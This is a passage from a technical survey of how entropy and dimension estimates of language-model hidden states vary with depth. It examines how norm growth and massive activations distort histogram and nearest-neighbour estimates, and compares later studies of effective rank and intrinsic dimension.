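| 8 | 6.4 | 0.10 | 531 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 11.7 | 0.18 | 534 | 0.9 |
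| 24 | 27.1 | 0.42 | 534 | 1.2 |
| 32 | 71.6 | 1.12 | 182 | 1.4 |

The typical activation is the median norm divided by 64, the square root of the number of dimensions (4,096). The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the median norm to that in the row above. At layers 8 to 24, about 8% of the norms were above 89, or roughly one per prompt, as expected if each prompt's first token has massive activations.

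From layer 8 to layer 32, the median norm grew elevenfold, or about 11% per layer. The square-root growth that Men and colleagues derived for untrained models would only double it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) offers a reason why the norm grows faster in trained models. A new block can change the residual stream substantially only if its output has about the same norm as the stream, so training makes the outputs of later blocks larger.

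Norms generally grow with depth in other models too. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers, they grow by about 4.5% per layer over most of the network. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) found that, after excluding the first token, norms rise gradually in LLaMA-7B and GPT-2, with a large jump in the last block. *Void in Language Models* (2025) also reports that average norms generally increase with depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compared models of equal width and found that the deeper ones had higher activation variance in their last layer.

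Activation norms don't grow steadily in every model. According to *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026), norms in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters stay fairly stable through the first three quarters of the layers and then rise sharply. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) also found large changes in norm at the first and last layers and small ones in between. An entropy estimate that mainly follows activation size should therefore have a different curve across layers in Qwen3 than in Llama-3.1-8B.

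### One extreme activation in a histogram

Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The smallest and largest will be near −3.6 and 3.6, so 40 equal bins between them are each about 0.18 wide. For a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and bins of width $\Delta$, the entropy in bits is approximately

$$H \approx 2.05 + \log_2\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}$$

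as long as the bins are not much wider than $\sigma$. Here it comes to about 4.5 bits, out of a maximum of 5.3.

If one activation of 1,000 is added, the 40 bins have to cover the range from −3.6 to 1,000, so each is about 25 wide. The original 4,096 activations all fall into the first bin, and the entropy drops to 0.003 bits, although their values haven't changed.

If the standard deviation of the ordinary activations then grows to 50 while the extreme activation stays at 1,000, the ordinary activations range from about −180 to 180 and occupy 12 or 13 bins, each about 30 wide. The entropy returns to about 2.8 bits, so one outlier and a change of scale have made it fall and then rise.

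| Activations | Bins from minimum to maximum (bits) | Bins always 0.18 wide (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Standard deviation 1, plus one of 1,000 | 0.003 | 4.5 |
| Standard deviation 50, plus one of 1,000 | 2.8 | 10.2 |
| Standard deviation 50 | 4.5 | 10.2 |

The values of 10.2 assume a sample large enough to fill about 2,000 bins. With bins of fixed width, the outlier makes almost no difference, but the 50-fold growth in scale adds $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6 bits. With bins that span the minimum to the maximum, growth alone doesn't change the entropy, because the bins widen by the same factor as the data. Growth raises the entropy only if an outlier keeps the range fixed while the other values grow.

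Adding more text doesn't reduce the outlier's effect, because the most extreme activation still sets the histogram's range. Computing a separate histogram for each token and averaging the results would limit the distortion to the first token's estimate.

Real outliers can be more extreme than the one in the example. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a largest activation of 2,622 in a hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, where the median magnitude was 0.2 and 99% of activations were below about 1.1. Forty bins covering that range would each be at least 65 wide, so nearly all the activations would fall into one or two of them.

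### Scale in nearest-neighbour estimates

Multiplying every hidden state by a factor $a$ spreads the same probability over a volume $a^d$ times as large. The density at each point falls by the factor $a^d$, so the differential entropy rises by the logarithm of that factor:

$$h(aX) = h(X) + d\,\log a$$

The nearest-neighbour estimate increases by exactly this term, because every distance $\varepsilon_i$ grows by the factor $a$ and the estimator multiplies the average log-distance by $d$. With whole hidden states as data points, $d$ is 4,096, so growth of 4.5% in one layer adds about 260 bits. The elevenfold growth from layer 8 to layer 32 in Shin's measurements would add about 14,300 bits if nothing else changed. With single activations as data points, $d$ is 1 and the same elevenfold growth would add 3.5 bits.

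Outliers affect a nearest-neighbour estimate much less than a histogram estimate. In the example with 4,096 ordinary activations and one of 1,000, the outlier contributes only one of 4,097 log-distances, so it changes the average by a few thousandths of a bit. The nearest-neighbour estimate can therefore be used to check the two-stage pattern. If it also falls over the first three layers, a few massive activations are unlikely to be the reason.

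Combining many prompts can cause a different problem when the data points are whole hidden states. The BOS token has the same hidden state in every prompt, so with 26 or more prompts its 25th-nearest neighbour is at a distance of zero. The estimator takes the logarithm of this distance, which is minus infinity, so the result depends on whether the code removes duplicates or adds a small constant to the distances.

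### Too few tokens for thousands of dimensions

The estimator's constant-density assumption is reasonable only if a token's $k$-th neighbour is close. In 4,096 dimensions, collecting more text hardly brings it closer, because the volume of a ball grows as the 4,096th power of its radius. Halving the distance to the neighbour therefore takes about $2^{4096}$ times as many tokens.

For example, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 independent dimensions has a true entropy of about 8,400 bits. Two random samples from it are typically about 90 units apart. Among 1,000 samples, a sample's 25th-nearest neighbour is still about 89 units away, barely closer than a typical sample. With this distance, the formula gives about 10,300 bits, which is 23% too high.

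Comparisons between layers avoid part of the problem. If two layers have the same number of tokens $N$, the same $k$ and the same $d$, all the constant terms cancel and the difference between the estimates is

$$\hat{h}^{(l)} - \hat{h}^{(l-1)} = \frac{d}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{\varepsilon_i^{(l)}}{\varepsilon_i^{(l-1)}}$$

A nearest-neighbour curve over whole hidden states is therefore the average log-distance between neighbouring tokens, multiplied by 4,096 and shifted by a constant. Distances grow when the vectors get longer and shrink when their directions become more similar, and the first effect can easily outweigh the second. If two tokens were perpendicular at layer 8 and their norms then grew elevenfold by layer 32, their cosine would have to reach 0.992 to keep the distance between them the same. Any smaller increase in similarity would leave the estimated entropy higher, even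 though the tokens pointed in more similar directions.

The factor $d$ can also exaggerate the change. If the hidden states vary along only 100 directions, doubling their length adds 100 bits to the entropy within those directions, but the estimate rises by 4,096 bits if $d$ is set to 4,096.

### Why the order of Rényi entropy matters

Multiplying $d$-dimensional activations by a factor $a$ adds $d\log a$ to their differential Rényi entropy at every order, so changing the order doesn't remove the effect of scale. But it can change which of two layers has the higher entropy. Changing the order can have a large effect when one bin holds most of the activations, as happens after an outlier has stretched the histogram's range.

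Suppose one bin holds a share of 0.9 and ten others hold 0.01 each. The Shannon entropy is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 10 \times 0.01\log_2 0.01 \approx 0.80 \text{ bits}$$

At order 2, the entropy is

$$-\log_2\left(0.9^2 + 10 \times 0.01^2\right) \approx 0.30 \text{ bits}$$

The ten small bins supply most of the Shannon entropy but hardly affect the result at order 2.

If the next layer has two occupied bins, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, its Shannon entropy is 0.72 bits and its order-2 entropy is 0.56 bits. Shannon entropy has fallen from one layer to the next, while order-2 entropy has risen. EntroDrop ranks blocks by this kind of change in entropy, so it could remove a block under one order and keep it under the other. This might explain Yang and colleagues' poor results with Rényi entropy, but that is a guess without knowing which order they used.

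### Could size and outliers explain the Llama and Mistral curves?

The histogram example suggests a possible explanation for the two-stage pattern. Massive activations would stretch the bins in the first few layers and lower the entropy estimate. The ordinary activations would then grow with depth and spread over more bins, raising the estimate again. Neither step would involve compressing or adding information about the text. This hypothesis comes from calculation, not experiment, but the available measurements fit parts of it.

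Massive activations may appear early enough to cause the fall, but the evidence is mixed. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, found that they first appear in the MLP block of the first layer in Llama-3.1-8B. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found that they emerge at layer 2 in Mistral-7B-v0.1, an earlier version of the Mistral model in the Salesforce study, but at layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B, which would be too late to cause a fall that ends at layer 3. It also found that the norm of the affected token keeps increasing after that layer in both models, so the two papers may disagree partly about when an activation counts as massive.

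The sizes of the activations are a bigger difficulty. Raman and colleagues measured first-token activations of about −300 and −275 in Llama-3.1-8B. Forty bins covering these values would each be at least 7.5 wide, while a typical activation is only 0.10 at layer 8 and 0.42 at layer 24. Almost all activations would still fall into one bin, or into two if a bin edge lay near zero. The predicted entropy curve would therefore stay near its minimum through most of the network and rise mainly near the end, when the last layer cancels the massive activations, whereas Yang and colleagues reported a gradual rise from layer 3. The worked example rises earlier only because its ordinary activations grow to 50, far larger than any Shin measured.

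The gradual rise is easier to explain if the outliers didn't set the bins, for example because the team used a common range for all layers and left out the first token. With bins narrow enough for the small activations at layer 8, growth in activation size alone would add about 3.5 bits by layer 32. But this explanation doesn't account for the initial fall, unless typical activations shrink for a few layers between the embedding and layer 8, where Shin took no measurements.

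Norm growth also doesn't match the rise in entropy in Yang and colleagues' heatmaps, which flattens. In Shin's data, norm growth adds 0.9 bits per dimension over layers 8 to 16, 1.2 over the next eight layers and 1.4 over the last eight, so its contribution increases with depth. The two studies used different text, and five depths give only a coarse curve. If the mismatch is real, something other than scale must be slowing the rise, such as token vectors becoming more similar or the distribution changing shape.

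If Yang and colleagues estimated their entropy curves from each block's output before the residual addition, the massive activations would affect the estimates only at the few layers that produce or cancel them.

For now, growing activation size is a plausible explanation for much of the rise in estimated entropy, especially in nearest-neighbour estimates, which increase as distances grow unless the analyst corrects for them. The case that outliers cause the fall is weaker.

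The curves that Yang and colleagues computed for different numbers of bins could provide a first test of whether outliers control the bins. When activations are spread smoothly over the range, going from 40 to 160 bins adds about 2 bits of entropy. In the example with the outlier of 1,000, it adds only about 0.03 bits, because nearly all the activations stay in the first bin. If the curves stay the same distance apart at every layer, that would show that outliers don't control the bins.

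### Four control measurements

Rescaling every hidden state to the same length before estimating entropy would remove the growth in norm. If the rise in entropy then disappeared, scale would be its cause. Rescaling changes little within a layer, because hidden states at the same layer mostly have similar norms, as *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports for seven Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The first token is an exception, and its extreme activations would still stretch the histogram's range after rescaling. If a typical activation in Llama-3.1-8B becomes 1, the first token's activation of −300 becomes about −36. Forty bins would still be about 1 unit wide, giving an entropy of about 2 bits, roughly half of what the ordinary activations would give alone.

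The second control is to leave the first token's hidden state out of the calculation. This exclusion has to happen after the model runs, because deleting the BOS token from the input would make another token the first, and almost any token develops massive activations in that position. Leaving out one token may not be enough in Mistral-7B, where Sun and colleagues (2024) also found massive activations on punctuation marks and on common words such as "and" and "of". Excluding every token whose hidden state has a norm above a chosen threshold would remove these as well.

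Removing massive activations from the model itself is a riskier test because it can break the model. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, perplexity became infinite, but setting them to their average values had almost no effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, Raman and colleagues found that zeroing the large values inside the MLP block, just before its last matrix, raised perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 6.9 to 7.1, while zeroing them in the block's output raised it to more than 20,000. These two results are hard to reconcile because both changes should keep the same massive activations out of the residual stream.

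A third control uses the same bins at every layer. Outliers then can't change the bin range, but scale still affects the estimate, so this control works best on rescaled hidden states. The bins also have to be narrow enough for the smallest activations. For data on the original scale, one can instead subtract the logarithm of the typical activation size from each layer's entropy, or $d$ times that logarithm for whole hidden states. This removes the part of the entropy curve that growth in activation size explains.

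The fourth control is to shuffle the 4,096 activations of each hidden state, using a different random order for every token. This preserves the values and norms but destroys the directions. Shuffling can't change an estimate from pooled activations, so the test is only useful for estimates from whole hidden states. If a nearest-neighbour curve keeps its shape after shuffling, that shape depends little on the arrangement of the activations, which is where any information about the text would have to be.

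Ning and colleagues used a similar control with a different measure. They rescaled the hidden states to length 1 and left out the first token, then used principal component analysis to plot them in two dimensions. Without rescaling, the long vectors of the later layers hid all other variation. After rescaling, the plots still showed a clear progression from layer to layer, so the directions of hidden states change systematically with depth. Ning and colleagues did not calculate entropy from the rescaled vectors.

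Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues came closest to testing the effect on entropy itself when they prevented the collapse of matrix entropy in Llama 3 8B. Their altered model may no longer have predicted text well, since Llama-3.1-8B performed badly when Raman and colleagues zeroed the massive values in the block's output. Skean and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the model intact and taking their measurements on the rescaled inputs to attention blocks. Neither study includes histogram or nearest-neighbour estimates.

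## Later measurements on Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-2

Several groups have since measured how hidden states change from layer to layer in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-2 models. None repeated the histogram or nearest-neighbour estimates of Yang and colleagues, so their results can't directly confirm the original curve. They do show how much the curve's low point, and even its direction, depends on the model, the measure and the choice of tokens.

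### Where the low point falls in each model family

Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, profiled eight instruction-tuned models: five sizes of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.2. For the layer-by-layer curves they used up to 100 tokens from each of 100 prompts in Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers. They pooled the tokens of all prompts, subtracted the average hidden state and took the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix. From these they computed effective rank and a second measure, the participation ratio:

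$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the $i$th eigenvalue's share of the total. The participation ratio also counts directions, but its logarithm is the Rényi entropy of order 2, so small shares count for less than they do in the effective rank. For four equal shares, the participation ratio is 4. For shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 1.06, while the effective rank is 1.2. Chakraborty and colleagues divide both measures by the number of eigenvalues $K$, which puts them between $1/K$ and 1.

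In all eight models, both measures are at their lower bound in the middle layers and rise in the final ones. They also start high in the Qwen models, especially the smallest ones. In Llama and Mistral, they are near the lower bound from the first layers.

The difference between the families matches the depth at which massive activations appear. They appear in the first layer of Llama 3 8B and layer 2 of an earlier Mistral-7B, but not until the fourth and fifth of 28 layers in Qwen2.5-7B. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that Qwen's first layers expand the input into a diverse representation, somewhat like an encoder. A simpler interpretation is that Qwen has a few layers before its massive activation, while Llama has almost none.

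Subtracting the average does not remove the effect of these activations. If 1% of the pooled tokens are first tokens, and they all share a vector 100 times as long as the other tokens' vectors, they still account for about 99% of the variance.

Dividing by $K$ also makes the curves hard to read near zero. In Llama-3-8B, $K$ is 4,096, so a layer that uses 40 directions has a value of 0.01 and looks almost the same as a layer that uses one. The normalised entropy of the 40-direction layer would be 0.44. Readers therefore can't tell from the curves whether the number of directions keeps falling until layer 3, or exactly where it starts to rise again.

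Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, found a low point in effective rank, followed by a late rise, in 14 Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral models. The prompts came from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each prompt, Eliasof subtracted the average over its tokens and computed the effective rank at five depths. The minimum was at one of the three inner depths in 99.97% of 19,880 combinations of prompt and model.

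In Qwen2.5-7B, Eliasof puts the low point at about 11% of the depth, roughly the fourth layer, where the massive activations again appear. There, the MLP block lowered the effective rank and the attention block raised it, in both models and on all three benchmarks tested. This fits the finding that MLP blocks write the massive activations. In Pythia-410M, the curve was nearly flat before training, as Skean and colleagues had also found.

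Goel and colleagues measured the matrix entropy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fine-tuned version of one of the Salesforce models, on 200 ShareGPT conversations between users and ChatGPT. Entropy is high at the first layer, drops sharply, climbs to a peak of 0.718 around layer 26 or 27 (counting from 0), and ends at 0.530 in layer 31. This curve is the closest of the later ones to the two-stage pattern, although it falls again at the end.

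In their second model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, entropy starts high, falls, and then rises to 0.469 at layer 28 (the layers are numbered 0 to 35). They describe the curve as high, low, high, but their table gives only 0.044 for the last layer.

The late fall may come from averaging. Each of the 32 rows in their table is the average of many tokens, which cancels what differs between tokens and keeps what they share. If a common direction accounts for 20% of every token's squared length and the rest is unrelated from token to token, that direction accounts for 96% of the squared length of a 100-token average. Once the model has cancelled its massive activations near the end, the 32 rows could therefore be almost parallel, with very low entropy, even if the individual tokens are varied.

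The averaging also makes the height of these curves hard to compare with others. Under the printed formula, the values are in nats and could reach 3.47 for 32 rows, so the peak of 0.718 would correspond to about two directions. If the team normalised the values without saying so, the same peak would correspond to about 12 directions.

### Giving every token the same length

To test whether differences in the length of token vectors cause the minimum, Eliasof subtracted the average from each vector and rescaled the results to the same length. The minimum still fell at an inner depth in 91.3% of cases, but the average rise from the minimum to the last layer shrank from 23.2 directions to 15.9.

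This looks like evidence that the tokens' directions become more alike, but it is weaker than the percentage suggests. With five depths, a curve with no pattern would have its minimum at one of the three inner depths 60% of the time.

The order of the two steps is a bigger problem. If 100 tokens are perpendicular, the first with length 100 and the others with length 1, the first token shifts the average by 1 unit along its own direction. Subtracting that average gives each of the other tokens a component of length 1 in the opposite direction, as long as its original vector. Rescaling keeps this shared component, so the effective rank is about 19 instead of nearly 100. One long token can therefore produce a low point even after all tokens have been rescaled to the same length. Leaving out the first token before computing the average would avoid this.

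### Changing the text, the sample and the prompt

Chakraborty and colleagues repeated their measurements with 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 samples. The ranking of the eight models hardly changed from 100 samples on, with rank correlations of at least 0.98 against the ranking at 1,000. Ten samples were too few, because the ranking by participation ratio then had a correlation of only 0.05 with the one at 1,000. Absolute values were less stable than rankings. For example, the participation ratio of Qwen-14B fell from 0.007 to 0.004 beyond 100 samples.

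They also compared Alpaca with Dolly, another set of instructions, and with WikiText. Rankings by effective rank agreed closely, with correlations of 0.88 to 1.00 between pairs of text sets. Rankings by participation ratio agreed less well, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.86, and the values themselves differed by up to a factor of three.

All of these checks concern the last layer. The curves over depth come from Alpaca alone, so they don't show whether the shape depends on the text. The team also capped the five columns with the highest variance and found the same ranking of models, but this test too covered only the last layer. The largest column there held only about 9% of the variance on average, whereas in the middle layers nearly all the variance lies along one direction.

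Eliasof provides better evidence on the curve's shape. In tests covering every layer of Pythia-2.8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, rewriting the instructions, reordering the answers or replacing one of them never moved the minimum, and the curves before and after each change had correlations above 0.997. This stability would be expected if a massive activation sets the minimum, because massive activations appear at the same layer whatever the prompt.

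In Qwen3-4B, Goel and colleagues found that entropy varied strongly from one conversation to another, especially in the first and last layers. Keeping only the 30% of tokens with the least certain predictions preserved the shape of the entropy curve across layers but reduced the variance between conversations by 48.4% in layers 0 to 6, 45.8% in layers 7 to 28 and 35.6% in layers 29 to 35.

The filter may also determine whether the first token is included. In ordinary text, the model can't predict the second token well, so the filter would keep the first. In a chat format, the second token is nearly always the same marker, so the filter would drop the first. The team doesn't say which format it used.

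### High-entropy layers as input to a draft model

Goel and colleagues at Qualcomm used entropy to choose hidden states for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Some draft models receive hidden states from the large model as input, usually from layers at fixed positions. Goel and colleagues instead searched for sets of layers whose hidden states, joined end to end, have high matrix entropy. They measured performance by the average number of tokens the large model accepts per pass.

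| Layers given to the draft model | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 4.00 | 4.40 |
| One layer, highest entropy in the later half | 4.24 | 4.58 |
| Three layers at the usual fixed positions | 4.20 | 4.64 |
| Three layers chosen by entropy | 4.29 | 4.59 |
| Three layers with the lowest entropy | 4.04 | – |

These scores are for one of four test settings. Across all four, choosing three layers by entropy beat the fixed positions by 1.6% to 2.2% on Qwen but was about 1% worse on Llama. The team attributes the Llama result to that model's layers being more alike, which leaves less to gain from choosing among them.

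The lowest-entropy set in Qwen consists of layers 0, 1 and 35. Its low entropy probably comes from layer 35 and is weak evidence about layers 0 and 1, so it probably doesn't contradict a curve that starts high. Joining hidden states end to end adds their Gram matrices, so layers with short vectors hardly affect the total. For instance, adding layer 5 to layers 23 and 35 changes the entropy only from 0.625 to 0.627.

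### Counting the bits in a learned binary code

In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to convert each hidden state into a string of zeros and ones and back, then measured the entropy of the strings. This method uses neither densities nor eigenvalues.

For Llama 3.2-1B, a hidden state has 2,048 activations. The network multiplies it by a learned matrix to get 8,192 numbers, replaces each negative number with 0 and every other number with 1, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to rebuild the hidden state. Training reduces three things together: the error of the rebuilt vector, the entropy of the binary digits, and the correlation between pairs of digits. If digit $j$ is 1 in a fraction $p_j$ of the samples, the entropy in bits is

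$$H = -\sum_j \left[\,p_j\log_2 p_j + (1-p_j)\log_2(1-p_j)\,\right]$$

(The printed formula has only the first term, which would give half a bit for a digit that is 1 half the time.)

The team first tested the method on artificial vectors, each the sum of a random subset of $r$ perpendicular directions. Such data contain exactly $r$ bits, and the method's estimates were close to $r$. Without the penalties on entropy and correlation, the estimates were clearly too high.

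Cho and colleagues then ran 262,144 texts from the Pile through Llama 3.2-1B and trained a separate network for each combination of layer and token position, with positions doubling from 1 to 1,024. Entropy rose with depth. Within each layer, it also rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, after more tokens in deeper layers. All values were below 700 bits. Cho and colleagues conclude that each layer has limited bandwidth for information about the context, and that deeper layers have more.

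Treating each position separately keeps the first token, with its massive activations, out of the estimates for later positions. The resulting curves have no mid-depth valley, and the team doesn't report an initial fall. However, the curves measure something different from prompt entropy, because each estimate compares many texts at one position rather than the tokens within one text.

The rise could still be partly an effect of scale. The training objective measures the absolute error of the reconstructed vector and gives the entropy penalty the same weight at every layer. If deeper hidden states have larger norms, removing a bit there adds more reconstruction error, so training will tend to keep more bits. The feature-extraction networks that the team trained on four layers of this model also had larger errors in deeper layers, rising from 0.004 at layer 5 to 0.04 at layer 14.

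The estimate in bits is an upper bound on the entropy of the code, because it sums the entropies of the digits as if they were independent. A sample of 262,144 texts contains at most $2^{18}$ different strings, so its empirical entropy is at most 18 bits, and the estimate can reach hundreds of bits only by assuming independence. Training penalizes correlations between pairs of digits but not more complicated dependencies.

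More context doesn't always raise the estimate. On a sentiment-classification task, the last token's entropy fell with more worked examples in the prompt, but it was still higher in deeper layers than in shallow ones.

### The rank of the map between layers in GPT-2

*CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used effective rank to measure how each layer of GPT-2 changes its input, not the hidden states themselves. The effective rank drops sharply at layer 3, so its match with the layer-3 turning point in Llama and Mistral is misleading.

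They ran 2,000 Wikipedia sequences through GPT-2 and subtracted the average from the vectors $H_i$ entering a layer and the vectors $H_{i+1}$ leaving it. They then found the matrix $T_i$ for which $H_iT_i$ comes closest to $H_{i+1}$, and counted its singular values above a fixed fraction of the largest. The count can be at most 768, the number of activations in each vector. It is 683, 740 and 728 for layers 0 to 2, drops to 323 at layer 3, and climbs steadily to 756 at layer 11.

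A layer that passed its input on unchanged would have a full-rank $T_i$, even if 99% of the variance in the hidden states lay along one direction. The drop at layer 3 therefore doesn't show that the hidden states there use fewer directions. Fu and colleagues also took the vectors from before the residual addition, where Skean and colleagues had found much less compression.

The pattern is weaker in the other decoders tested. Llama-3.2-1B shows only a gradual reduction in rank, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs shows a mild one. In a repeat of the analysis with a method that allows for non-linear changes, the rank stayed high throughout. RoBERTa, an encoder, had a high rank at every layer in both analyses.

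### Intrinsic dimension

The usual estimators of intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which data vary locally, use only ratios of distances to neighbours, whereas the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator of entropy uses the distances themselves.

The simplest version, TwoNN, takes the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours and forms $\mu = r_2/r_1$. Suppose the density is constant nearby. The nearer neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. A ball with a radius $x$ times smaller has a volume $x^d$ times smaller, so

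$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}$$

The median ratio is $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane and 1.07 in ten dimensions. The value of $d$ that best fits $N$ observed ratios is

$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\mu_i}$$

A more general estimator, GRIDE, uses neighbours further away, such as the second and the fourth.

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) applied GRIDE, an estimator of intrinsic dimension, to the tokens of single prompts in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B. The prompts were 2,244 texts from the Pile, each cut to 1,024 tokens. Intrinsic dimension rose to a peak in the early to middle layers and then fell, and two other estimators gave similar curves. The values were around 10, far below the 4,096 activations in each hidden state.

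Studies that use one token per text also find a peak. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) reported it in transformers trained on proteins and images. In the protein models, it spanned roughly the first third of the network. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) found the peak in language models. It was much smaller for random text and absent in untrained models, so the architecture alone can't explain it.

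*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) measured intrinsic dimension at the last token of 50,000 Wikipedia sequences of 100 words each. It peaked in the middle layers of every model, and again near the end in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), the peak intrinsic dimension was between about 19 and 22 in GPT-2 and five other models, although their hidden states had between 768 and 2,048 dimensions.

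The choice of rows can reverse a result for intrinsic dimension, as it can for matrix entropy. Viswanathan and colleagues found that shuffling the tokens raised the intrinsic dimension within a prompt, while earlier work on the last tokens of many prompts found that shuffling lowered it. Viswanathan's group explains that the first measure reflects how the tokens of one text relate to each other, and the second reflects the variety of texts in the collection.

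### High local dimension with low matrix entropy

Intrinsic dimension peaks in the early-to-middle layers of Llama and Mistral, where Chakraborty and colleagues found that hidden states lie close to one direction. These findings are compatible because matrix entropy weights each direction by its total variance, while intrinsic dimension depends on the distances between close neighbours.

For example, suppose the first token has length 100 and points in one direction, while the other 999 tokens have length 1 and are spread evenly over ten other directions. The effective rank is 1.7, compared with 10 without the first token. The intrinsic dimension stays at about 10, because the first token is not a near neighbour of any other token and contributes only one of the 1,000 ratios.

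A component that all tokens share has a similar effect. Adding the same vector of length 10 to the 999 ordinary tokens doesn't change the distances between them, so their intrinsic dimension stays the same. But if the vector points in a new direction, the effective rank falls from 10 to about 1.1 unless one subtracts the average first.

Growing activations don't affect intrinsic dimension either, because multiplying all hidden states by the same factor leaves the ratios unchanged, so it is a useful check on the two-stage pattern. In close relatives of the two Salesforce models, the intrinsic dimension of a prompt's tokens rises up to the early-to-middle peak and falls after it. The entropy curve of Yang and colleagues shows roughly the opposite pattern. A direct comparison would need both measures on the same model and the same tokens, with and without the first token.

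### The measurements side by side

Several of these studies differ in model, text, measure and tokens all at once, as the following table shows. The first three rows repeat the earlier measurements for comparison.

| Study | Models | Text | Measure | Tokens | Curve over depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | Web, Wikipedia, legal, medical | Histogram, nearest-neighbour and Rényi entropy | Treatment of BOS not stated | Falls to layer 3, then rises |
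| Skean and colleagues | Pythia-410M | Wikipedia | Matrix entropy | Within each prompt | Lowest around the middle |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | School mathematics | Matrix entropy | Within each prompt, with BOS | Collapses in the first layer, recovers late |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | Alpaca | Effective rank, participation ratio | Pooled over prompts, average subtracted | High, then at the floor, late rise |
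| Chakraborty and colleagues | Llama 3, Llama 3.2, Mistral-7B | Alpaca | Effective rank, participation ratio | Pooled over prompts, average subtracted | Near the floor from the start, late rise |
| Eliasof | 14 models, including Qwen and Mistral | Multiple-choice questions | Effective rank | Within each prompt, average subtracted | Early or middle low, late rise |
| Goel and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ShareGPT | Matrix entropy | Most uncertain 30%, averaged into 32 rows | High, sharp drop, rise to layer 26 or 27, lower at the end |
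| Goel and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | ShareGPT | Matrix entropy | Most uncertain 30%, averaged into 32 rows | High, low, peak at layer 28, very low at the end |
| Cho and colleagues | Llama 3.2-1B | The Pile | Entropy of a learned binary code | One position at a time, across texts | Rises |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-2 | Wikipedia | Rank of the map between layers | Pooled over sequences, average subtracted | High, drop at layer 3, steady rise |
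| Viswanathan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B, OPT 6.7B | The Pile | Intrinsic dimension | Within each prompt | Rises to an early or middle peak, then falls |
| *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* | Several, including Pythia, Qwen and OLMo | Wikipedia | Intrinsic dimension | Last token, across texts | Middle peak, in some models a second late one |

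## What the low-entropy and rising layers encode

Skean et al. and Queipo-de-Llano et al. interpret low matrix entropy in the middle layers as a sign that the model has reduced the text to its abstract content. In the three-phase account, later layers then expand this content into a prediction of the next token. Entropy alone can't confirm this, because it doesn't depend on what the directions in the hidden states represent. Confirming it requires testing what each layer's hidden states can be used for.

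Most of the available task results come from studies that use matrix entropy or a related measure. They are therefore more relevant to the mid-depth valley than to the two-stage pattern, in which entropy is already rising in the middle layers.

### Text embeddings from the middle layers

Search engines and text classifiers often represent a whole text as one vector, called an embedding. Skean and colleagues took embeddings from every layer of Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba and BERT models and tested them on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). The tasks include sorting bank customers' questions by topic, clustering research papers and rating how similar two sentences are. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last layer. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network.

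Picking the best of two dozen layers after seeing the scores would produce a small gain by luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a gain of 16%. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also ran 32 MTEB tasks on five decoder-only models with up to 8 billion parameters. Scores peaked between 25% and 75% of the depth, where they were 10% to 20% higher than in the early and late layers.

This is good evidence that middle layers provide better text features in these models, but the evidence that low entropy is the reason is much weaker. BERT's prompt entropy stays high throughout and Mamba's curve is fairly flat, yet their middle layers also outperform their last ones. Low entropy doesn't seem to be enough for good features either, since Llama 3 8B's matrix entropy collapses in the first of its 32 layers, but its embeddings don't perform best until at least a quarter of the way through.

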